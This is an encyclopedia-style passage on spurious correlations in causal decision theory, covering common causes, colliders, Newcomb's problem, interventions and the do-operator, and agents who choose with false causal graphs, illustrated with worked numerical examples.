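# Spurious correlations in causal decision theory: what they are, and whether the theory ever recommends acting on them

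## What is a spurious correlation in a decision?

A correlation between an option and a good or bad outcome is spurious, or merely evidential, when the option does nothing to produce the outcome. Causal decision theorists hold that a rational agent ignores such correlations when she chooses. Causal decision theory is a family of theories that all rank options by what each would bring about. It developed in the 1970s and early 1980s as a rival to evidential decision theory, which ranks options by how good the news would be that one had taken them. The two approaches agree in most everyday choices, because acts that are correlated with good results usually produce them. They disagree when the correlation is spurious.

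Philosophers dispute whether the theory always lives up to that. Several recent versions use causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects, to distinguish what an option causes from what it is only evidence for. Critics including Wolfgang Schwarz and Reuben Stern have described decisions in which some of these versions recommend an option because of a spurious correlation. Judging those cases requires being precise about what a correlation is and how two things can be correlated when neither influences the other.

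### Correlation without influence

Two things are correlated when learning about one changes the probability of the other. Events A and B are positively correlated when P(A & B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), negatively correlated when it is smaller, and independent when they are equal. Statisticians often use the word more narrowly, for how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but David Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, counts any failure of independence as a correlation. The wider sense suits decisions because any change in a probability can change an expected value.

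A causal graph consists of variables and arrows, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a court orders an execution, the captain signals two riflemen, who both fire, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Arrows run from the court to the captain, from the captain to each rifleman, and from each rifleman to the prisoner's death. Anyone who hears the first rifle can be sure that the second has fired too, but neither shot affects the other, so stopping the first rifleman would not save the prisoner from the second.

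The captain's signal is a common cause of the two shots. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, turned this pattern into a principle in his posthumous book *The Direction of Time* (1956): if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, some earlier event causes both, and the correlation disappears once we take that event into account. The common cause then "screens off" one effect from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are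 ill on 7.3%. Among the tainted nights alone, however, the illnesses are independent, and the same is true among the untainted nights.

A variable is a *collider* on a path if two arrows on that path point into it. Learning its value can make its causes correlated even if they were independent before. Papineau's example is high blood pressure. Suppose that anxiety and body weight both raise blood pressure and are unrelated in the general population. Among people with the same blood pressure, they will be negatively correlated, because a calm person with high blood pressure is likely to be heavy. A researcher who studied only patients at a hypertension clinic would therefore find a correlation between anxiety and weight that isn't due to either one's effect on the other.

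An example that Papineau takes from Pearl, for a different purpose, shows the effect exactly. A bell rings if and only if two fair coins land with the same face up. Before you know whether the bell rang, learning that the first coin landed heads leaves the probability of heads on the second at one half. Once you know it rang, heads on the first makes heads on the second certain. Neither coin affects the other. Knowing that the bell rang is enough to create the correlation, without anyone selecting a sample.

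Shared trends are a more contested source of spurious correlation. In Elliott Sober's example, from *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen steadily, for separate reasons. Over eight years, the sea levels are 22, 23, 24, 25, 28, 29, 30, 31 and the bread prices are 4, 5, 6, 10, 14, 15, 19, 20. Both are below their averages in the first four years and above them in the last four. So half the years have above-average sea levels, half have above-average bread prices, and half have both, whereas only a quarter would have both if the two were independent. Sober concludes that Reichenbach's principle is false, because the two are correlated even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

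The economist Kevin Hoover replied that Sober's example contains no true correlation. As Iñaki San Pedro reports in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, a later reassessment, Hoover distinguishes an association, which is a feature of a sample, from a correlation, which is a feature of the probability model behind it. Frequencies are a guide to probabilities when the observations resemble separate draws from one unchanging urn. Yearly sea levels don't, because a high sea this year makes a high sea next year likely, so one cannot read a probability off the eight-year table. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that illnesses also last more than a day, so the same reasoning might rule out the theatre troupe example.

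Daniel Steel sided with Sober on this point, showing that mixing data from two periods, in each of which sea levels and bread prices are independent, can produce a dependence within a single probability model. San Pedro agrees that the correlation is genuine but calls it purely formal, because it results from combining early and late years and needs no causal explanation. It disappears once we specify whether the year was early or late. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, criticizes both the attempts to explain the example away and the attempts to show that it makes no practical difference, and proposes a revised principle.

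This dispute matters less for a theory of choice than for Reichenbach's principle. Suppose someone knows Sober's table but not which of its eight years she is being asked about. If she learns that bread was expensive that year, she should go from being half confident that the sea level was high to being certain of it, whatever we call the relation in the table. A baker who raises his prices still has no effect on the level of the Adriatic.

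Other correlations fit the common-cause pattern badly for different reasons. A dart that lands in an inner ring has also landed in the larger ring around it, as a matter of geometry. If a two-kilogram brick splits in two by pure chance and one piece weighs 1.2 kilograms, the other must weigh 0.8, and no earlier event screens off one weight from the other. Measurements on entangled particles are correlated in a way that no earlier state of their source could screen off. A definition of "spurious" that required a hidden common cause would miss all of these, so it is safer to define the term by what is absent.

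### What makes a correlation spurious for a chooser

In a decision, a correlation between an option and a state or outcome is spurious when it is not due to the option's influence on that state or outcome. This differs slightly from ordinary scientific usage, since scientists tend to call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other. In a decision, the direction of causation also matters. Suppose a gene makes people want to smoke. The gene causes the smoking, but smoking does not give anyone the gene, so the correlation between the option (smoking) and the state (having the gene) is spurious in the decision, although a biologist could rightly call it causal.

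Spurious correlations can be stable, lawful and very useful for prediction. Papineau uses the example of smoking and cancer. If a gene caused both and tobacco were harmless, smoking would still be a good predictor of cancer. A life insurer would be right to charge smokers more, but the correlation would not give a smoker a reason to stop.

Nancy Cartwright made this contrast central to the philosophy of causation in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), which starts from a letter she received from TIAA-CREF, a company that insures college teachers. The letter said that the company's policyholders live longer on average than people who buy insurance from commercial companies serving the general public, but conceded that owning a policy would not make her live longer. Presumably the sort of person who can buy such a policy tends to live longer with or without it. Buying one is therefore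 not an *effective strategy* for living longer, however strong the association, because an effective strategy must be connected to its goal by a causal law. Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, disputes Cartwright's further claim that mere regular co-occurrence is too thin a notion of causation to make sense of such strategies. Her conclusion about the insurance does not depend on how that dispute is settled.

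Chance is objective probability, the kind used in a causal model, while credence is an agent's own degree of belief. Two things can be independent in their chances but correlated in someone's credences. For example, the tosses of a coin of unknown bias are independent in chance, but if the first lands heads, that is some evidence that the coin favours heads, so it raises one's credence that the next will land heads too.

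Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* gives a more elaborate example. Two meteorologists, Jim and Kim, forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, and both hold that the rain and the bad air are independent. Jim puts the chance of each at 0.8, Kim puts it at 0.4, and you know that one of them is right about both. If you trust them equally, your credence in bad air is 0.6. You then see rain from your window in New Orleans. Rain was twice as likely on Jim's forecast as on Kim's, so your credence that Jim is right rises to two thirds, and your credence in bad air in Shanghai rises with it to about 0.67. You are right to update this way, even though you were certain throughout that the rain and the bad air had no causal connection.

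Causal graphs constrain chances, but an agent deliberates with her credences. If her uncertainty links her choice to some state, as it links the rain to the smog, she may still treat one as a sign of the other even when the two are independent in chance.

### Two ways of valuing an option

Any theory of choice under uncertainty needs some link between acts and probabilities. A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reasons that if he is going to pass his exam, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to overlook that studying makes passing more likely. Evidential decision theory corrects him by weighting each outcome with the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act:

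V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(S & A)

Here A is the option, the sum runs over the possible states S, and u(S & A) is how much the agent values S together with A. P(S | A) is her credence in S supposing she takes A, defined as P(S & A) divided by P(A). Since P(pass | study) is higher than P(pass | don't study), the student should study if passing matters enough to him. But a conditional probability reflects every correlation between the act and the state, whatever its source. It measures how auspicious an act is, in the encyclopedia's terms, while a chooser should care how efficacious the act is.

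David Lewis proposed a formula in 1981 that builds causation into the states themselves. A *dependency hypothesis* is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend, and fail to depend, causally on what she does now. She is usually unsure which such hypothesis is true. Lewis has her value an option under each of them and weight the results by how far she believes each hypothesis:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A)

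The important difference is that each weight, P(K), is the agent's credence in the hypothesis K without any supposition about what she will choose. If taking A would be evidence for K, that evidence doesn't affect the calculation. The act may still change the probabilities of outcomes within a single hypothesis. In a closely related theory that Brian Skyrms developed at about the same time, the agent holds fixed a full specification of everything outside her influence, then uses probabilities conditional on the act for the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's formula agrees with Skyrms's once one expands u(K & A) in that way, and both agree in ordinary cases with an older proposal by Robert Stalnaker, who used the probability that a state *would* obtain if the agent were to act.

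An example with a gene illustrates the two formulas. Half of a population carries the gene. Among carriers, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer; among non-carriers, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking doesn't change the cancer rate in either group. The causal graph has arrows from the gene to smoking and to cancer, but none from smoking to cancer. An agent knows all this, has no other evidence about whether she carries the gene, and values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. Her expected values in each condition are as follows.

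| | She carries the gene | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −50 + 10 = −40 | −10 + 10 = 0 |
| Abstain | −50 | −10 |

The evidential calculation uses the probability that she has the gene given each option. Smoking carriers make up 40% of the population and smoking non-carriers 10%, so 80% of smokers carry the gene. By the same reasoning, 20% of abstainers carry it. The expected value of smoking is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 0 = −32, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × (−10) = −18. Evidential decision theory, applied in this straightforward way, therefore recommends abstaining.

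Lewis's calculation uses two dependency hypotheses. In the first, she carries the gene and has a 50% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes. In the second, she lacks the gene and has a 10% chance either way. Her credence in each is 0.5. The expected value of smoking is 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 0 = −20, and that of abstaining is 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × (−10) = −30. Causal decision theory therefore recommends smoking. The difference of 10 is the value she places on smoking itself, which leaves her 10 better off in either column of the table. If she abstained, she would give up that 10 and gain only evidence that she lacks the gene.

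The case is artificially simple, because the whole correlation between smoking and cancer is spurious. Most correlations that bear on real choices are partly spurious and partly causal. When an act is correlated with other causes of a result, the difference between P(result | act) and P(result | no act) overstates or understates the act's effect. To find the act's average effect, Papineau compares those who act with those who do not while holding the other causes fixed, then averages the differences, weighting each by how common that combination of other causes is.

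Now suppose that smoking itself adds 5 percentage points to the risk of cancer in each group. The cancer rate is then 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 15% = 47% among smokers, against 18% among abstainers. Smoking causes 5 points of that 29-point gap, and the gene accounts for the other 24. Causal decision theory counts only the 5 points against smoking, while evidential decision theory counts all 29. On the causal theory, the value of smoking therefore falls from −20 to −25, which is still better than the −30 for abstaining. The theory would recommend abstaining only if smoking added more than 10 points to the risk, because the expected harm would then outweigh the agent's benefit from smoking.

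Pooling carriers and non-carriers can also make smoking look protective when it is harmful. If smoking still adds 5 percentage points to the risk of cancer, but the gene makes people less likely to smoke, so that 20% of carriers and 80% of non-carriers do, then 23% of smokers and 42% of non-smokers get cancer. An agent who relied on these overall rates would smoke to avoid cancer, even though smoking raises everyone's risk.

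### Newcomb's problem

The most famous case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

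| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time, whichever way she chooses, and she cares only about money. Under the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so evidential decision theory favours one-boxing. Under Lewis's formula, the two dependency hypotheses are that the million is in the box whatever she does now and that it is absent whatever she does now. If her credence in the first is q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, for every value of q, so causal decision theory favours two-boxing.

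Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the gene case. The agent's choice is correlated with the contents of the box, but nothing she does now can alter them. Stern applies Cartwright's terms here, in which one-boxing is an ineffective strategy for getting rich. One-boxers argue mainly that they end up far richer than two-boxers. Two-boxers usually reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who gets the million would have had another thousand by taking both boxes. Stern agrees with two-boxers that an agent's beliefs about causal influence bear on what it is rational for her to do, but he does not want to dismiss Newcomb's problem as a case where people get paid for being irrational. He thinks causal decision theorists should explain how their advice fits the truism that one should choose whatever one expects to leave one better off, or else explain better than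 they usually do why one should depart from it.

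## How are causal models meant to keep spurious correlations out of a choice?

Papineau once wrote that the evidential rule, to do whatever makes the results one wants most probable, seems to need no further justification. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed a way for causal decision theorists to keep that rule and change only the description of what one does. An agent who wonders whether to smoke can ask how probable cancer is given that she smokes, or given an action that causes her to smoke. The two probabilities differ when a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and the theory of causal graphs explains why and by how much.

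### From arrows to probabilities

The arrows in a causal graph don't specify probabilities, so drawing conclusions about probabilities from them requires an assumption that links the two. The standard one is the *Causal Markov Condition*, under which a variable is independent, given its direct causes, of everything it does not affect either directly or indirectly.

In the gene example, the gene is the only direct cause of smoking, and smoking does not affect cancer. The condition therefore requires smoking and cancer to be independent among carriers and among non-carriers. They are, since half of carriers and a tenth of non-carriers get cancer whether or not they smoke. The condition does not require independence in the population as a whole, where 42% of smokers and 18% of abstainers get cancer.

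The condition also lets one work out the probability of any complete case by multiplying one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. With g, s and c for the values of gene, smoking and cancer:

P(g, s, c) = P(g) × P(s | g) × P(c | g)

For a carrier who smokes and gets cancer, this is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

In larger graphs it is hard to see which independences follow. Pearl and his collaborators reduced the problem to a check on the graph called *d-separation*. It determines whether X and Y must be independent once you know the values of a set of variables Z, which may be empty.

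1. List every path between X and Y, following arrows in either direction.
2. Z blocks a path if the path contains a member of Z that is not a collider on it.
3. Z also blocks a path that contains a collider, provided that Z includes neither the collider nor anything the collider affects.
4. If Z blocks every path, X and Y are independent given Z in any probability distribution that satisfies the Causal Markov Condition.

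The only path between smoking and cancer runs back from smoking to the gene and forward to cancer. The gene is not a collider on this path, so the path is open until one learns whether the person carries the gene. In Papineau's example, the path between the two coins runs through the bell, which is a collider, so it is blocked until one learns whether the bell rang. Learning about an effect of the bell, such as whether a sleeping dog woke up, can also open it. Variables joined by an open path may be correlated, but they don't have to be.

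The condition is plausible only for sets of variables that include the common causes of their members. Without the gene, the graph would have no path between smoking and cancer, but the two would still be correlated. Entangled particles are a harder exception. Stern notes in *The Chances of Choices* that one response, from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is to exclude them from the condition's scope.

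### What an intervention does

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz imagines that people who take some substance get a certain disease less often. Perhaps they care more about their health than other people do, so they exercise more, and the exercise protects them. Researchers could test this in a trial by paying some people to take the substance and giving others a placebo. If the explanation is right, the correlation should disappear among the participants, because taking the substance for money isn't a sign of caring about one's health.

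The payment is an *intervention* in the technical sense, a cause that sets a variable and is independent of the variable's other causes in the model. One can add it to the graph as a separate variable, I, with a single arrow into the variable it sets. In the smoking case, I has three values, which make the person smoke, make her abstain, or leave her alone. Under the third, the gene influences her smoking as before.

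D-separation explains why this breaks the link with the gene. The only path from I to the gene runs through smoking, where the arrows from I and the gene meet. Smoking is a collider on that path and blocks it, so I is independent of the gene. The path from I to cancer passes through the same collider, so I is also independent of cancer.

Suppose we take 1,000 people from the population in the gene example. A lottery makes 100 of them smoke, makes another 100 abstain, and leaves the other 800 alone. The expected results are as follows.

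| | People | Share with the gene | Share who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone, smoke | 400 | 80% | 42% |
| Left alone, abstain | 400 | 20% | 18% |
| Made to smoke | 100 | 50% | 30% |
| Made to abstain | 100 | 50% | 30% |

Among people whose smoking the lottery didn't decide, smokers are more likely to carry the gene. People assigned to smoke carry the gene at the same rate as everyone else and get cancer as often as people assigned to abstain.

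This is one reading of do(A=a), Pearl's notation for interventions. On the *conditioning* reading, one adds the variable I to the model and conditions on the value of I that sets A to a. Conditioning on A alone is not enough. In the example, 370 of the 500 people who smoke for any reason carry the gene, or 74%. If you know only that someone smokes and then learn that the lottery made her do it, your credence that she carries the gene should fall from 74% to 50%. It changes because smoking is a collider, so knowing that she smokes opens the path between the lottery and the gene.

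On the *deletion* reading, one adds nothing. One deletes every arrow into A, fixes A at the value a, leaves everything else in the model alone and recomputes the probabilities. Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, use a formula of this kind, following Pearl. One takes the product of factors that the Causal Markov Condition provides and drops the factor for A. In the gene example, the factor to drop is P(s | g):

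P(g, c | do(s)) = P(g) × P(c | g)

Adding up the cases with and without the gene gives a probability of cancer of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, whatever the value of s. Ordinary conditioning on smoking gives the 42% because it weights the two cancer rates by 0.8 and 0.2, as 80% of smokers carry the gene.

The deletion reading works the same way in deterministic models. To make the first rifleman in Pearl's firing squad hold his fire, we replace his rule, "fires if and only if the captain signals", with "does not fire" and keep all the other rules, including the second rifleman's.

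The two readings yield the same probabilities as long as the added variable meets the definition of an intervention. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that one can regard the probabilities after an intervention as a kind of conditional probability. But the conditioning reading requires an intervention to be an event that may or may not happen, and to which an agent can assign a credence. On the deletion reading, an intervention is an operation on a model, which anyone can carry out on paper even if no actual cause could set the variable in that way.

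### One rule for both camps

Glymour and Meek adopt the conditioning reading. They think much of the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced, because both sides can accept the evidential formula, under which an option's value is its expected value conditional on taking it. The two sides disagree about whether the agent should condition on the act itself, as evidential theorists hold, or on an intervention that brings the act about, as causal theorists hold.

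In the gene example, the agent values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. Conditioning on the acts themselves gave −32 for smoking and −18 for abstaining, so by that calculation she should abstain. If she instead conditions on interventions to smoke or to abstain, her probability of cancer is 0.3 in both cases, which gives −20 for smoking and −30 for abstaining. Lewis's formula gave the same values, so by either method she should smoke.

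Stern points out that someone who chooses a value of I has one more option than someone who chooses whether to smoke, because she can also decline to intervene and leave her smoking to her genes and habits. In this example she would then smoke with probability 0.5, so the option is worth 5 − 30 = −25, halfway between the other two. Stern welcomes the extra option because people often seem able to choose whether to interfere with the status quo.

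The same method applies to Newcomb's problem. The agent's disposition causes both the forecast and her choice, but an intervention on the choice is independent of the forecast. The million is therefore equally probable under an intervention to take one box and an intervention to take both, so taking both is worth $1,000 more.

Philosophers had already tried to derive causal verdicts from the evidential formula. In the 1980s, Ellery Eells, Huw Price and others argued that an agent who considers all her evidence, including which box she feels inclined to take, will no longer treat her choice as further evidence of what the predictor did. That may be right if the predictor relied only on her inclination. The argument fails if the predictor also considered whether she would act on it. Glymour and Meek's approach avoids this problem because an intervention is by definition independent of the forecast,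 however the predictor works. Critics have since disputed whether a real choice is an intervention, and whether an agent must regard even an intervention as independent of the things it does not affect.

Stern finds the proposal appealing because, if it worked, one-boxers and two-boxers would no longer be relying on two irreconcilable rules of rational choice. They would instead disagree about what it takes to make a genuine choice, a question on which one could hope to find arguments as well as intuitions.

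### Pearl's formula and Hitchcock's metatheory

Pearl built the intervention into the definition of expected utility:

U(a) = Σ P(y | do(A=a)) × V(y)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y, and V(y) is how much the agent values each. If the agent smokes, the possible outcomes are the pleasure of smoking with cancer, worth −90, and the same pleasure without cancer, worth 10. The formula gives 0.3 × (−90) + 0.7 × 10 = −20, as before.

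This calculation agrees with Lewis's formula because both consider carriers and non-carriers separately and weight the two groups by the agent's unconditional credences. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, points out that probabilistic theories of causation and of decision face the same problem with spurious correlations. Both deal with it by dividing the possibilities in a carefully chosen way and conditioning on each part.

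Causal graphs have practical advantages over Lewis's dependency hypotheses. The philosopher James Joyce objected that people cannot entertain anything as detailed as a dependency hypothesis, let alone assign it a probability. A causal graph can be as small as the agent likes, provided that it contains the common causes of its variables. Lewis's own remedy was to use counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, as shorthand for large classes of dependency hypotheses. They give causal verdicts only under a special interpretation, on which the past would have been the same had the agent acted otherwise.

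Eells complained, and Stern agrees, that even if this gives the right answers, it gives them for the wrong reason. Most people who would smoke in the gene example have no opinion about the correct theory of counterfactuals. They reason that smoking doesn't change anyone's genes, which a graph represents directly.

In 2016 Hitchcock drew a broader lesson, which he calls *causal decision metatheory*. As Stern explains it, people who discuss a decision problem should use a causal model to make explicit both their assumptions about what causes what and the question they are asking. In the gene example, an insurer who wants to know how many smokers will get cancer should use 42%, while a woman who wants to know what would happen if she intervened on her own smoking should use 30%. Both figures come from the same model, and someone who cites one against the other has confused two questions. Stern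 accepts the metatheory but not Pearl's formula. One of his objections is that the formula doesn't save the agent any work, because P(y | do(A=a)) has no definite value until she has specified a causal model that includes A.

### When causation leaves no correlation

An intervention can also reveal an influence that the statistics hide. In one of Stern's cases, an oracle tells you that smoking damages the body in a way that raises the risk of lung cancer, and that a genetic condition both makes people smoke and lowers their risk. The two effects happen to balance, so smokers get cancer exactly as often as everyone else. You don't know whether you have the condition.

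Stern gives no figures, so the ones here are made up for illustration. Suppose that half the population has the condition, and that 80% of those people smoke, compared with 20% of the others. The cancer rates are as follows.

| | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 25% | 50% |
| Abstain | 10% | 35% |

Smoking adds 15 percentage points to the risk in both groups. The cancer rate is 30% among all smokers (0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50%) and also 30% among all abstainers (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 35%), so smoking and cancer are uncorrelated even though they are causally connected.

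Deleting the arrow from the condition to smoking recovers the effect of smoking on cancer. Under do(smoke), each group has a weight of one half, and the probability of cancer is 37.5%. Under do(abstain), it is 22.5%. With the same values as before, Pearl's formula gives −27.5 for smoking and −22.5 for abstaining, so the agent should abstain. The evidential formula gives −20 for smoking and −30 for abstaining, so it recommends smoking.

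Causal modellers call this *path cancellation*. The Causal Markov Condition allows it, because an open path need not produce a correlation. Most modellers exclude such cases by also assuming *faithfulness*, which rules out independences that do not follow from the graph. Stern believed that decision theorists had overlooked the possibility that acts and states could be causally connected but evidentially independent. Exact cancellation would take a coincidence, but partial cancellation can mislead an agent just as badly. With these values, the evidential formula recommends smoking unless the cancer rate is more than 10 percentage points higher among smokers than among abstainers, however harmful smoking is. A rule that only told agents to discount suspicious correlations would not help here, because there is no correlation to discount.

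### Choosing with a false graph

All of these calculations assume that the causal graph is correct. Suppose the woman in the original gene example has never heard of the gene and draws a single arrow from smoking to cancer. No arrow points into smoking, so she has nothing to delete, and her probability of cancer given do(smoke) is the ordinary conditional probability of 42%. Pearl's formula then gives the evidential values, −32 for smoking and −18 for abstaining, and so recommends abstaining.

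Under causal decision theory, an agent should ignore correlations she takes to be spurious, but the agent here takes this one to be causal, so it would be unfair to blame the theory for this result. Stern says explicitly that he is concerned with what agents should do given their beliefs about causal graphs, whether or not those beliefs are reasonable. Still, the example shows that the formula offers little protection to an agent who is wrong about the causes.

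Economists have studied such mistakes in some detail. Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, describes an agent who includes all the right variables but reverses one arrow. She is deciding whether to take a dietary supplement that has no effect on her health, and she is healthy half the time either way. A chemical in her blood reaches an abnormal level only when she is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement. The true graph therefore has arrows from both the supplement and her health to the chemical, but she believes that the supplement affects the chemical and the chemical affects her health.

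Suppose she estimates each link in this chain correctly from a record of 800 past cases, and she took the supplement in 200 of them.

| | Healthy, normal chemical | Unhealthy, normal chemical | Unhealthy, abnormal chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took it | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Did not take it | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The chemical was normal in 500 cases, and she was healthy in 400 of those, or 80%. She was never healthy when it was abnormal. Taking the supplement guarantees a normal level, so her model implies an 80% chance of good health. Without the supplement, the level is normal only half the time, so her model implies a 40% chance. She concludes that the supplement raises her chance of good health by 40 percentage points, though it is worthless. If she values good health at 1, she would pay up to 0.4 for the supplement.

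The size of this illusion depends on her behaviour. When she takes the supplement more often, the record contains more cases in which she was unhealthy with a normal chemical level, so a normal level looks like a weaker cause of health. If she takes it in a share s of cases, the gain she perceives is 0.5 / (1 + s). Spiegler looks for a *personal equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which every action she sometimes takes seems best to her, given the data that the pattern generates. For a cost k between 0.25 and 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which she is indifferent and takes the supplement in a share (1 − 2k) / 2k of cases. At a cost of 0.4, that share is one quarter, as in the record shown above.

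The do-operator does not correct her mistake, because her false graph has no arrows into the supplement. In this example, a cruder method would have worked better: comparing her health with and without the supplement would have shown that she was healthy half the time either way, and she would have kept her money. Spiegler observes that an agent with enough data who believes only that the supplement might affect health directly does not make this particular mistake.

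Her graph also contradicts her own data. If the supplement worked only through the chemical, taking it should make no difference to her health among cases with a normal level. But in those cases she was healthy all 300 times without the supplement and only 100 of the 200 times with it. Spiegler suggests that she may not notice because her model directs her attention to some correlations and not others, or because she lacks data on the direct relation and uses the chemical as a surrogate. In *Fooling Agents with Causal Misperceptions*, he adds that reasoning about many variables at once is hard, so people settle for a few correlations among a small number of them.

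In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) gave experimental subjects menus of conflicting causal models. Many subjects readily worked out which correlations a model predicted and rejected models that contradicted the data. They report that subjects performed well because the task called for qualitative rather than quantitative inference. The supplement buyer's mistake therefore looks avoidable, at least for someone who is shown a rival model.

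Ellis and Thysen asked whether an observer could discover such beliefs from choices alone. In their example, a doctor is considering a drug for Alzheimer's disease that reliably reduces plaques in the brain. The doctor has simulated data on 80 patients, some of whom also have tangles, another kind of protein deposit.

| | Healthy | Diseased | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plaque, no tangles | 18 | 12 | 60% |
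| Plaque, no tangles | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| No plaque, tangles | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Plaque, tangles | 9 | 21 | 30% |

Overall, 50% of patients without plaque are healthy and 40% of patients with it, so plaque looks harmful. But patients with plaque do better than others with the same tangle status. Among patients without tangles, 70% of those with plaque are healthy and 60% of those without it. Among patients with tangles, the rates are 30% and 20%. Given these data, the doctor's decision depends on her causal beliefs. If she thinks that plaque causes tangles, she will use the overall rates and prescribe the drug. If she thinks that tangles cause both plaque and disease, she will average the rates for patients with and without tangles, weighting each group by its share of all patients. Half of the patients have tangles, so she will expect 50% to be healthy with plaque (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30%) and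 40% without it (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%), and she will not prescribe the drug.

Ellis and Thysen prove that an observer who sees how such an agent's choices vary across data sets can identify both the shortest causal chains by which the agent thinks her action affects the outcome and the outside factors for which she adjusts. Longer chains that the shorter ones already imply make no difference to her predictions. The proof assumes that she cares about a single outcome and that no variable in her graph has two direct causes without an arrow between them. The supplement buyer's false chain meets the second condition, but the true graph does not. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, obtain a related result from an agent's preferences among interventions. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, they reveal a causal model along with the agent's probabilities and values.

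When an agent's past choices generate her data, they can also reinforce her belief in a false graph. Ellis and Thysen describe a firm that believes productivity depends only on education, when in fact the two are correlated among majority workers but not among minority workers. The more majority workers the firm hires, the more valuable education appears, so the firm has a reason to hire more people from the better-educated group. Its hiring may therefore strengthen its mistaken belief, unlike the supplement buyer's habit, which weakened her illusion.

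### Do people treat their own choices as interventions?

Glymour and Meek's proposal does not settle whether people think of their choices as interventions. The psychologists Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, suggest that people deliberate by imagining interventions on simplified causal models. Someone who reasons this way will not treat her own act as evidence of its usual causes, just as a researcher who pays participants to take a substance learns nothing about their concern for their health from the fact that they took it.

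Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009), reported four experiments on this hypothesis. In the first two, participants chose on the basis of the causal structure of the decision rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. Someone could make the same choices using a rule of thumb about what causes what, so this result doesn't show how participants represented the choice itself. The other two experiments therefore compared how people treat choices with how they treat interventions, and participants treated the two similarly.

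These results support a description of how people reason, but they do not show that people reason well or that their choices are free of the causes in a model. People may conceive of their choices as interventions and be mistaken. Hagmayer and Sloman discuss limits to their account, including self-deception, which they regard as a case of faulty causal inference in choice.

Having a causal model does not always improve a decision. *How causal information affects decisions* (2020) reports that causal models helped people in unfamiliar situations, but people with experience of a domain became less confident and chose less accurately when given one.

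## Can an agent's beliefs tie her choice to something she knows she cannot affect?

An agent's beliefs can tie her choice to something she knows she cannot affect if she is unsure of the chances. Glymour and Meek relied on the Causal Markov Condition to make an intervention independent of everything it does not affect, but that condition constrains only chances. An agent can be certain that her choice does not affect an outcome and that the two are independent in chance, yet still have good reason to treat her choice as evidence about the outcome. If she then values her options by conditioning on her choice, she will act on a spurious correlation.

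### How uncertainty about chances creates a correlation

Suppose an agent is considering an act A and cares about an outcome O. She considers two *causal hypotheses* possible, each made up of a causal graph and a chance distribution that fits it. Both hypotheses have the same graph, in which A and O are unconnected, but their chance distributions differ.

| | Her credence | Chance of A | Chance of O | Chance of both |
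|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis K₁ | w | p₁ | q₁ | p₁q₁ |
| Hypothesis K₂ | 1 − w | p₂ | q₂ | p₂q₂ |

David Lewis's *Principal Principle* says, roughly, that if you know the chance of something, your credence in it should equal that chance. Someone who is unsure of the chance should therefore average the candidates, weighting each by her credence in it:

Cr(A) = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂

Cr(O) = wq₁ + (1 − w)q₂

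Cr(A & O) = wp₁q₁ + (1 − w)p₂q₂

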